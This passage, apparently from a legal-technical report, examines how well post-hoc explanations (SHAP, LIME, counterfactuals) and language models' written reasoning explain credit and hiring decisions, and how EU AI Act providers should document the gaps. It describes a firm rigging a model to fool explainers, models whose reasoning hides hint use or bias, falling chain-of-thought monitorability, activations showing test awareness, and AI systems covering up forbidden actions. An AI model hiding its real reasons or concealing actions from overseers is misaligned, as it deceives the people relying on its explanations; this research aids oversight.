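The theorem, though, depends on what the reader knows about the model. If tree depth is limited to six but the credit officer has only been told "decision trees", the officer can't rule out a deeper tree, and the negative result applies. Günther and colleagues conclude that someone has to communicate the limit along with the explanation. A provider can do this, and information about stability can serve a similar purpose.

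A limit can also be too loose to help. One can merge 800 trees of depth six into a single tree by attaching the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on, for a total depth of up to 4,800. SHAP is then informative in principle, but the proof only guarantees a difference for samples of around 2^4,800 people. Even for one tree of depth 30 the figure is over a billion. (For the 800 trees this is a crude estimate, because together they are much less flexible than a single tree of depth 4,800. A better bound might give a far smaller number.)

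Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem either. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, although the result for anchors requires a technical condition. They also hold when the explainer is honest and computes everything exactly.

The objection succeeds on one point, because in this theory a reader learns something only by ruling out a behaviour with certainty. An analyst who expects a trained model to be fairly smooth can often make good guesses from a SHAP chart, and Günther and colleagues accept such explanations as a heuristic for debugging or exploring data. They leave a probabilistic version of the theory to future work. Post-hoc explanations of real models can therefore still be useful, but the results mean that a provider can't close an explainability gap just by running SHAP and passing on the chart, since the people who receive it expect something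 they can rely on in the individual case.

### Explanations of the same decision disagree

Explanation methods can conflict on ordinary trained models as well as in worst cases. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, with a bankruptcy counting towards the denial in one and against it in the other.

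The researchers then applied six methods (LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients) to models trained on several datasets, including records of 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation in several cases, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their data had 20 features instead of seven. Random noise probably didn't cause the disagreement, because the researchers used samples large enough for the results to settle.

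Some disagreement between explanation methods is expected. A gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to one applicant's data, while SHAP compares the applicant with other people, so both can be right about different things. The disagreement becomes a problem when somebody has to present one list of factors as the reason for a decision. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers, who preferred SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it conflicted with another method. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with their own intuition (32%). Neither is evidence about what the model did, and trusting an explanation because it matches intuition is especially risky if the model has learned something strange.

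More recent results on the German loan data are slightly more favourable to the methods. In *XALIGN* (2026), two versions of SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for the loan's duration, its amount and the status of the applicant's current account, though they sometimes gave different directions or sizes of effect for the same range of values. *XALIGN* treats agreement as a practical sign of a robust explanation. That seems sensible for finding cases that need a closer look, but methods that share a weakness can agree and all be wrong.

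A single method can also give different explanations of the same decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the model and the applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a different random comparison sample of 100 people, a size common in SHAP's official tutorials. On Give Me Some Credit, a lending dataset with 45,000 entries, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. On the much smaller German dataset, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. These figures are for one kind of neural network and a small comparison sample, so they aren't a general error rate for SHAP. But they show that a provider can't assume SHAP will be stable on its own data because it was stable on another dataset.

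Explanations of confident predictions were generally more stable, but for several types of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were less stable. The provider therefore cannot assume that explanations are stable even in clear-cut cases.

*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested robustness with a neural network trained on American census data. The average score was 13.5 for SHAP, 17.8 for LIME and 85.0 for DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal workings. But stability alone is not a sufficient reason to choose a method. When Hwang and colleagues replaced SHAP's random comparison sample with a few typical profiles, repeated runs agreed much better. A provider that looked only at stability would have chosen this version, even though its top-three lists usually differed markedly from those SHAP produced with the full dataset.

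### Hiding a biased model

SHAP and LIME both run the model on made-up inputs, many of which don't resemble real people. Mixing one customer's age with another's work history can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) showed that a dishonest firm could exploit this.

Researchers built a loan model that decided purely by gender and a harmless one that used only the size of the loan instalments relative to income. They then trained a detector to distinguish real applicants from made-up ones, so that the finished system could send real applicants to the gender model and made-up ones to the harmless model. The explanations were based mostly on made-up applicants, so they mostly described the harmless model, while real people got decisions based on gender.

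On the German loan data, LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. The version built to defeat LIME made the same decisions as the original gender model every time, but the version built to defeat SHAP did so only 80% of the time. The test set had only about 100 applicants, the bias was as crude as possible, and anyone who read the code would have found the detector.

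The attack is seven years old and worked against the standard tools of its day, but later research hasn't solved the underlying problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews proofs that a firm can make an unfair model look fair even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model itself. According to the review, these proofs construct particular attacks and don't show that every audit must fail.

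### Choosing a convenient explanation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* argues that in a dispute, such as one over a refused loan, a firm can get a flattering explanation through ordinary technical choices, without rigging its model. The firm picks the method, its settings, the model and often the group of people with whom SHAP compares the applicant. In a toy example with two population groups, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost all of the importance from one feature to the other.

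In one test, a typical model trained on the German loan data had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. The bank could truthfully tell the same applicant either that asking for a smaller loan would change the decision or that repaying it sooner would. In another test, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a tree-based model also worked for a logistic regression model that had reached the same decision.

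On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person who got the same prediction from both. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so the difference isn't a fault in SHAP, and each explanation may be faithful to its own model. But a firm can then choose between equally accurate models by how their explanations look. The paper concludes that an examiner who can run the model should test its decisions directly and ignore the firm's explanations. This is good advice for questions such as whether women are refused more often, but it doesn't help an applicant who has only a letter and can't run the model.

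Even the way data is prepared can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which sorting ages into bands changed the importance that SHAP gave to features, including when the trained model stayed the same. Firms also band ages for ordinary reasons, so an outsider would have trouble telling whether a firm did it to get a convenient explanation.

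In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could tell when an explanation had been cherry-picked. They imagine a woman who is refused a loan and told that she would have got it with up to €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender doesn't mention that she would also have got it if she were a man.

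In an experiment on census data, an explainer claimed to choose the counterfactuals with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had all the code and could regenerate every candidate. The auditor found nothing wrong in the first ten cases, because the selected explanations had as few changes as the best alternatives. When the auditor checked 100 cases, eight exposed the explainer. When the explainer instead claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, ten cases were enough to expose it, since ties were much rarer. Detection therefore depends heavily on how precise a rule the firm has committed to. A firm that picks its rule after seeing the candidates can usually find one that fits the explanation it chose.

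Applicants might at least hope to use a strange explanation to challenge the bank's decision. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, which contradicts common sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines what such a conflict proves. If the common-sense rule is right, the model must be wrong somewhere near the applicant, perhaps about people who want slightly more money. But it may still be right about this applicant, so the bank could accept the criticism and stand by the refusal.

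## Why language models are harder to explain

The methods in the previous section work on a table of named features, such as income and age. A company that ranks job applicants with a large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) gives the model free text, usually a job description and a CV. This text has no obvious features for SHAP to divide the result among. If each word of a 600-word CV counts as a feature, SHAP has to average over 2^599 sets of the other words to score each one, and most of those sets are scraps of text that no applicant would write. A recruiter would also learn very little from a contribution of +0.02 for the word "led", since its meaning depends on whether the applicant led a team or was led by someone else. Reading the model directly is impractical because it consists of billions of numbers.

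Unlike a credit-scoring formula, a language model can also write an explanation of its own output. If a recruiter asks why an applicant came fourteenth, it writes a fluent answer within seconds. If those answers were reliable, most of the explainability gap would disappear.

### The hint test

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers cannot easily observe the process that produced an answer, so they test whether the chain of thought is faithful to that process by looking for behaviour that the text does not account for.

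The usual test plants a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint:

1. The model answers a question without any hint and picks, say, B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint that favours a wrong answer, say D. One hint states that a Stanford professor believes D is correct, and another puts D in a fake answer key.
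3. If the answer changes to D, the hint counts as having influenced it. Young sets all other cases aside.
4. Another language model reads the written reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young found 10,276 influenced answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, a rate of 69.7%.

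Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used the same six kinds of hint in their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that they found faithfulness rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a recruiter can't assume that a detailed explanation is accurate. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

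Young's rates for individual models run from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Comparing these with the 2025 rates can't show how much newer models have improved, because Young also retested DeepSeek-R1 and got 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Within Young's results, the newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen scored higher than their predecessors, while model size explained almost none of the variation in rates.

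The faithfulness rate also depends heavily on the choice of judge. Young ran a second check on the same answers, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. The keyword check is easier to pass because it accepts reasoning that mentions a professor without making clear that the answer depended on the professor. The test may also be slightly unfair to the models, because any extra sentence might change the answer to a difficult question, and some of the changed answers will be D by chance. A provider that quotes a faithfulness rate to its customers therefore needs to state how it measured the rate.

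For recruitment, the differences between hints may matter more than the average. The reasoning acknowledged a hint from an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for a claim that the model had previously chosen the hinted answer. The cues in a job application, such as a famous referee or a note that the firm shortlisted this person last year, are more like the last two hints.

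A recruiter may also never see the reasoning, because some products display only the final answer. Young's rougher keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression. That may go too far, since the models were instructed to select one answer and a short reply has little room for anything else. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

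### Hiring and loan decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on decisions much closer to those in Annex III than exam questions with planted hints are. These included whether to interview a job applicant and whether to approve a loan. The hiring test used 1,336 combinations of a CV and a job description.

A separate language model first suggested factors that might influence the decisions, such as gender or the ability to speak Spanish. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that factor, and the model under test decided on both. If one version succeeded significantly more often than the other, the factor had an influence. The researchers then read the model's reasoning for the pairs with different decisions. If the model cited the factor in at most 30% of that reasoning, they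 recorded an "unverbalized bias", where "bias" means a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. In its written reasoning, the model described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but as a concern outweighed by good creditworthiness when it approved the loan. It did not cite religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

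If a bank passed on the first text, the applicant would receive a reason that was relevant, easy to follow and consistent with the file. Someone would notice the fault only by comparing that text with the other version.

In the hiring task, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by up to 5.1 percentage points, and QwQ-32B favoured Black applicants by the same amount. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, but its reasoning didn't cite the language often enough to pass. The other six models did cite Spanish often enough, so the omission isn't inevitable. The effects are small, the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of those detected, and all seven models date from 2025. However, the researchers counted a factor as cited even when the reasoning dismissed it as irrelevant, so their method probably misses some misleading explanations.

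A provider can run this kind of test without access to the model's internals, by changing one detail in several hundred CVs and counting the decisions that change. The result describes a general tendency but doesn't establish why one applicant ranked fourteenth. It also covers only the factors that a person or a model selected for the test.

### Is written reasoning still worth reading?

The argument for reading a chain of thought is that it can be useful even when it is incomplete. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a related argument that when a difficult task needs many intermediate steps, a model has to write some of them down, as a person does in long division, so the text is part of how it gets to the answer.

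This is a good argument for reading a model's reasoning when it writes software or plans an experiment, but a weaker one in recruitment, because a language model can probably sort a CV into "interview" or "reject" without writing anything first. Any reasons it does write may therefore have played little part in the decision.

The argument may also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better tend to do more without written reasoning, and some kinds of training can increase models' control over it. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects written reasoning to become a poorer basis for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security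 Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend from the institute's own testing. Explaining a rejection to an applicant also depends on the written reasoning containing what drove the output, although it is a different task from monitoring for dangerous behaviour.

### Reading the model's internals

If the written reasons are unreliable, one could try to look inside the model. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer for each piece of text it reads. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to break these computations into parts that people can understand, and to work out how the parts combine to produce behaviour.

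Nobody has a single figure for how much of a model's behaviour this work explains. One rough measure comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of components that ideally each have a recognisable meaning. If the components captured everything important, the model would work just as well with the rewritten activations. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that rewriting a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was an extrapolation in a forum post and applied to the tools of 2024. Researchers have since developed others.

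One of these is Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates, for every word in the model's vocabulary, how strongly the activations at a given layer push the model towards eventually producing that word. This gives a list of concepts that seem to be active while the model works. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a round-up of recent research, about 25 concepts are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

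That share understates how much they matter. Researchers gave models a question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replaced the internal representation of "spider" with "ant", and saw the answer change from 8 to 6. Similar swaps redirected between 54% and 70% of the answers to 50 two-step questions. But when they removed the ten most active concepts at each position, the models could still classify text and find answers in a passage, while their multi-step reasoning collapsed. Sorting CVs is closer to classification. The part of the model that people can now read may therefore be the part that a recruitment tool needs least, although the experiments didn't involve CVs. (Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that picks out intermediate steps more reliably, and ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.)

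Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Another is that reading a model's text may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, which Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

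Lindsey argues that because models' text may reveal less in future, it is more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for reading activations, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so descriptions that leave out important information do badly. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its text never mentioned this.

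For a recruitment system, the most interesting result is that the descriptions can reveal personal traits, such as gender or occupation, that a model has inferred from context. A provider might discover that its model infers gender from CVs without names. The provider would still have to test whether the inference affects the ranking, for example with pairs of CVs altered to suggest different genders.

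Like other post-hoc explanations, the descriptions can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't directly reward faithful or understandable text. The round-up adds that the tool produces false specific details, that recurring themes are more trustworthy, and that generating hundreds of words to interpret one activation takes a lot of compute. An auditor can use such a description as a lead and check it by other means, but a recruiter who put it in a rejection letter might be telling the applicant something false.

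### What suppliers must pass on

These internal methods all need access to the model's activations, which in practice usually means having its weights. A small recruitment software company often has neither, because it sends each CV to another company's model over the internet and gets text back. The recruitment company is still the provider of the high-risk system and has to meet Article 13 with whatever information its supplier gives it.

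Three provisions of the Act oblige suppliers to help:

| Provision | Who owes the information | What they owe | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | The provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations, with a minimum list of contents | Expressly protected |
| Article 25(2) | The original provider of an AI system that somebody else turns into a high-risk system | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, where relevant | Expressly protected |
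| Article 25(4) | A supplier of a model, tool or component used in a high-risk system | The information, access and assistance set out in a written agreement | Not mentioned |

General-purpose AI models can perform many different tasks, and they include the large language models behind most chatbots. The minimum list of information in the European Commission's *Annex XII* is mostly about how to connect to such a model. It includes the intended tasks, licence, architecture, number of parameters, maximum input length, and the type and origin of the training data. It doesn't include the weights, and it has no item on explaining outputs or on how faithful the model's written reasoning is.

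Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must not only cover the list but also give system providers a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own obligations. If a supplier knows that its model's stated reasons often omit what influenced the answer, that is a limitation a recruitment company needs to know about before it presents those reasons to employers. It is harder to argue that the supplier must run new faithfulness tests, or hand over the weights so that the customer can run its own.

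The duty in Article 25(4) may be wider because the agreement must enable the provider to "fully comply" with the Act. In the European Commission's *Article 25*, the 2026 amendment adds AI models to the products covered, so a company that supplies only a model clearly has to sign an agreement. The agreement must specify "technical access", but the Act doesn't define that term. It could mean access to the model's weights or only a test account. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary standard terms for these agreements, which would help small providers, who have little bargaining power with the largest AI companies.

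Article 25(2) deals with a different situation, for example when a firm starts using a general chatbot that isn't high-risk to rank applicants. The firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker must cooperate with it. But the maker doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the firm with all of a provider's obligations and no right to help under Article 25(2).

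A provider that downloads a model with freely available weights can run a Jacobian lens on it but may get no documentation. Article 53(2) exempts the model's maker from the documentation duty if the licence is free and open-source and the weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses systemic risk. The maker must still publish a summary of the training content. Article 25(4) also has an open-source exemption, but it excludes general-purpose AI models. On a literal reading, a firm that downloads such a model would therefore need a written agreement with its maker, which seems impractical because the maker may not know that the firm exists.

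### What suppliers may withhold

Article 53(1)(b) applies "without prejudice" to the protection of intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. This phrase comes before both the general duty and the reference to Annex XII, so a supplier could try to use it to withhold even items on the minimum list, such as the number of parameters. If that argument always succeeded, the list would not guarantee customers any information. The better reading is probably that a supplier may protect details such as its exact training methods or the weights, but must still tell customers about the limitations they need to know. Article 53(7) places trade secrets obtained under the article under the Act's confidentiality rules, which suggests that the legislators expected suppliers to disclose some secrets.

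Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, which contains the duty to agree on information and access. The reference to paragraph 3 may be a numbering mistake, because that paragraph only settles when a product manufacturer counts as the provider and doesn't oblige anyone to hand over anything. The European Commission's non-binding summary describes the protection as applying throughout. A recruitment company can still argue from the text that a supplier can't use paragraph 5 to withhold what full compliance requires. The supplier would reply that ordinary trade-secret law protects it anyway, and that the two sides can settle confidentiality in their contract.

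That contract can also cover information that neither Annex XII nor a court is likely to produce in time. A recruitment company could ask for the results of any faithfulness tests, access to the model's written reasoning as well as its final answers, and notice before the supplier changes the model. The company needs that notice because its own tests with altered CVs apply only to the version it tested. If the supplier's engineers can't explain why the model prefers one CV to another, the contract can't secure that explanation, even if they disclose everything they know. The provider has to record this gap differently from a refusal to answer.

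## Recording explainability gaps in the technical documentation

Providers must record in the technical documentation both a supplier's refusal to answer and any part that nobody can explain. Annex IV lists the documentation's minimum contents, but neither it nor Article 11 has a heading for things the provider can't explain. The duty to record them follows from the other headings, because a provider can't complete several of these truthfully without mentioning the gap. The amended Article 11(1), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also requires the documentation to give authorities the information they need "in a clear and comprehensive form".

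The 2026 amendment rewrote part of Article 11 but did not change Annex IV. The Commission could still add a heading for explainability gaps, because Article 11(3) allows it to amend the annex as technology develops (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 11*).

### Where each gap belongs

The points that matter most for explainability, as they stand in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV*, are these:

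| Point | What the provider records | Gap that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | How it developed the system, including any pre-trained systems or tools from third parties | A supplier won't disclose how its component works |
| 2(b) | The system's general logic, key design choices, the relevance of the parameters, and trade-offs | No known method explains a part of the model |
| 2(e) | Which technical measures deployers need to help them interpret outputs | The explanation exists, but its readers can't use it |
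| 2(g) | Tests, metrics, logs and signed reports | An explanation method gives unreliable results |
| 3 | Capabilities, limitations, sources of risk, and the measures actually in place | What any of these gaps means in use |
| 7 | The harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of other solutions | How the provider meets Article 13 despite the gap |

For a third-party component, the provider should record what it requested from the supplier, when it asked, and how the supplier replied. If a recruitment company asks its supplier how faithful a language model's written reasons are and gets no answer, the entry under point 2(a) should read "not disclosed" instead of "not explainable", because the supplier may still have to help.

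Point 2(b) is the hardest to complete for an opaque model. It requires "the relevance of the different parameters", which probably means the factors that influence the output and can hardly mean every number inside a neural network. The provider can't fully describe these factors for the network that condenses account transactions into several hundred numbers. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", but an item still applies when the provider doesn't know the answer. The honest course is to describe what is known, such as the input data and the purpose of training, and to state what isn't known.

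The same point requires the provider to record trade-offs between technical solutions for meeting the high-risk requirements, which include accuracy and transparency. A provider that rejected a scorecard because a model with 800 trees predicted defaults better has made such a trade-off, so the file should show how much less accurate the scorecard would have been. Without that figure, an assessor can't tell whether the provider accepted the explainability gap for a large gain in accuracy or a small one.

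Point 2(e) covers the technical measures *needed* for interpreting outputs, while point 3 covers those *put in place*. Comparing the two entries therefore reveals any measure that the provider found necessary but never built, such as a warning to credit officers about unreliable scores.

A missing explanation can count as a limitation "in performance" under point 3, even if the system's scores are accurate. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which depends partly on the provider's sales materials. If the provider advertises a reason for every score, a failure to give reliable reasons is a limitation in performance. Even if it doesn't, point 3 separately requires the documentation to cover foreseeable sources of risk to fundamental rights, which would include a wrong reason that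 prevents an applicant from spotting discrimination.

Point 7 requires the most writing because no harmonised standard covers Article 13 yet, so a provider has to describe its own solution in detail. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only classification and leaves compliance with the requirements to later guidelines. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already provides use cases and examples.

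### A complete entry for a credit-scoring model

The following entry is for a hypothetical provider that sells the 800-tree model to banks. All its numbers and other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part concerned | The 800-tree model (version 2.4) that turns 20 features of a loan application into a credit score |
| Question left open | Which feature lowered a refused applicant's score the most? |
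| Cause | The available method gives unstable results. No supplier has withheld information. |
| Methods and settings | SHAP, with the exact calculation for decision trees. The provider drew 1,000 refused applications at random and explained each one, then re-ran each explanation with a new random comparison sample of 1,000 past applicants, the largest that the product's response time allows. The model and the application stayed the same. The provider also tried a counterfactual search, which found two or more equally small changes for 610 of the applications. |
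| Test result | The top-ranked feature changed in 140 of the 1,000 re-run explanations (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 16%) |
| Provisions affected | Article 13(1) and (2) and Article 14(4)(c). The gap also limits what a bank can tell applicants under Article 86. |
| Safeguard | The software runs each explanation five times. If the top feature isn't the same every time, it displays no main reason and sends the application to a credit officer for a full review. |
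| Person responsible | The head of model validation, who signed and dated the test report on 14 January 2028 |
| Trigger for review | Retraining, a change of features or SHAP software, or a repeat test with 175 or more changes in 1,000. Otherwise, 12 months after the last review. |

The settings matter as much as the result, because a provider can make every re-run match by using the same comparison sample each time. The result would then be 0 changes in 1,000, but the explanations would be no better. An assessor who knows only the percentage can't tell whether the method is stable or the provider fixed the sample.

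The 14% also understates the problem, because two runs can agree by chance. If two features compete for first place in every unstable case, two runs will disagree at most half the time, even when each feature is equally likely to win. The 140 disagreements therefore suggest that at least 280 applications have no settled main reason. The safeguard uses five runs because an evenly balanced pair of features would produce the same winner five times in a row only once in 16 attempts. Banks would have to review about a quarter of refusals by hand, or more. The provider should record that as well, because a bank without enough credit officers might switch the safeguard off.

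The review threshold of 175 changes allows for random variation between tests. If the instability hadn't grown since the first test found 140 changes, a second test on 1,000 other applications would reach 175 less than 2% of the time. A threshold of 145 would often trigger a review even if the instability hadn't grown.

This test measures stability, not faithfulness. A faulty method that named income as the main reason for every refusal would pass perfectly. To claim that the 860 unchanged explanations are right, the provider needs a different test, such as one on a model built so that the true main reason is known in advance.

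The statement "The model is a black box, so individual scores cannot be explained" would be of almost no use to an assessor. It doesn't identify which part of the system is unexplained or which question can't be answered, and it's probably too sweeping, since the provider can say how often the model is wrong and how its average score changes with income. It also gives no reason to look again when a better method appears. The opposite claim, "SHAP explanations are available for all decisions", is just as vague. Both statements could be true of the system in the worked entry, but an assessor would not learn from either that at least one refusal in seven has no dependable main reason.

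### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized firms may supply the Annex IV information in simplified form. The amendment extends this option to small mid-caps, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many companies that sell scoring or recruitment software would qualify.

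A firm that chooses this option must use a form that the Commission has to create and that outside assessors must accept. The Commission does not appear to have published the form yet. Until it does, a small firm that wants to start its documentation early has only the full list in Annex IV to work from.

The simplification changes how a firm presents the elements but doesn't remove any of them. The same subparagraph of Article 11(1) requires providers of any size to draw up the file so that it demonstrates compliance. A ten-person company may therefore describe its development process in a paragraph, but if its model has the same unstable explanations as a large competitor's, it needs much the same entry. Most of the fields above take one line, and most of the effort goes into running the test. If the form had a single box for "limitations", providers would be tempted to leave the test out,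 so it would be better for the Commission to ask separately what the provider tried and what it found.

### Keeping the entry current

A provider must draw up the technical documentation before it places the system on the market and must keep it up to date. This duty is in the first subparagraph of Article 11(1), which the amendment didn't replace (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 11 Technical Documentation*). Under point 6 of Annex IV, the documentation must also describe relevant changes to the system over its life.

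Explainability gaps can change even when the system doesn't. A provider that wrote in 2024 that no tool could turn a language model's activations into readable text would have to revise that entry now that natural language autoencoders exist, even if only to note that their descriptions are too unreliable for rejection letters. A gap can also grow if a bank starts lending to a new group of customers, because more of its applicants may then fall into regions where SHAP is unstable.

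Under the amended Article 72(3), the technical documentation includes the provider's plan for monitoring the system after sale. A provider can therefore set a date and sample size for the repeat test in that plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to credit scoring.

Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A bank that builds its own model keeps this file with the records that financial services law already requires. For products covered by both the AI Act and the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, Article 11(2) requires a single file covering both sets of rules.

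The Act doesn't expressly require a provider to keep superseded versions of an entry, but overwriting them would be a mistake. If someone disputes a 2028 refusal in 2031, the authority needs to know how unstable the explanations were in 2028, and an entry updated since then may describe a different model. The provider should also keep the old model, the test code and the lists of random draws, because otherwise nobody can check the figure of 140. Data protection law may require the provider to delete the applicants' personal data earlier, and the signed report and the logs may then be the only evidence left.

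### Scoring explanation methods against Annex IV

Choosing and running a test takes effort, so a provider might prefer to cite a published score for its explanation method. Sovrano and colleagues calculated such scores for separate parts of the Act, including Article 11 and Annex IV.

They treat three aspects of faithfulness as mandatory for the technical documentation. An explanation should name only features that influenced the output (no false positives), leave out only features that didn't (no false negatives), and cover the model's whole rationale (completeness). On their scale of 1 to 5, SHAP gets 5, 5 and 3. Dividing each rating by 5 gives 1, 1 and 0.6, and because the three count equally, the faithfulness score is:

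(1 + 1 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.87

The same calculation gives SHAP 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for level of detail. The average of its three scores is 0.76, the highest overall score for Annex IV. RuleSHAP, which summarises a model as if-then rules selected using SHAP, is second with 0.73. Partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one feature, are third with 0.70. LIME, anchors and two counterfactual-style methods get no score because they explain only single decisions, and the researchers interpret Annex IV as concerning the whole system.

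Dividing by 5 slightly inflates the scores, because a method that doesn't exhibit a property at all is rated 1 and so scores 0.2. If the lowest rating counted as 0, SHAP's faithfulness score would be 0.83. The ranking would stay the same, since the same change applies to every method.

The ratings are a bigger weakness. The researchers first asked ChatGPT for estimates, then revised every one after reviewing the literature, but a first estimate can still bias later judgements towards it. The ranking for faithfulness is also fragile. If SHAP's rating for false negatives fell from 5 to 4, its score would drop to 0.80 and tie with RuleSHAP. The researchers' sensitivity test varied only the legal weights, not the ratings. For faithfulness under Annex IV, the weights are all equal and cancel out, so that test couldn't have revealed a problem.

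SHAP's top mark for false negatives is hard to defend even when the calculation is exact. Suppose a model gives 3 risk points to people with neither a mortgage nor a car loan (they have no credit history), 0 points to people with one of the two, and 1 point to people with both. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is 1. For an applicant with both loans, who also scores 1, SHAP calculates the contribution of the mortgage as:

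½ × (0.5 − 1) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0

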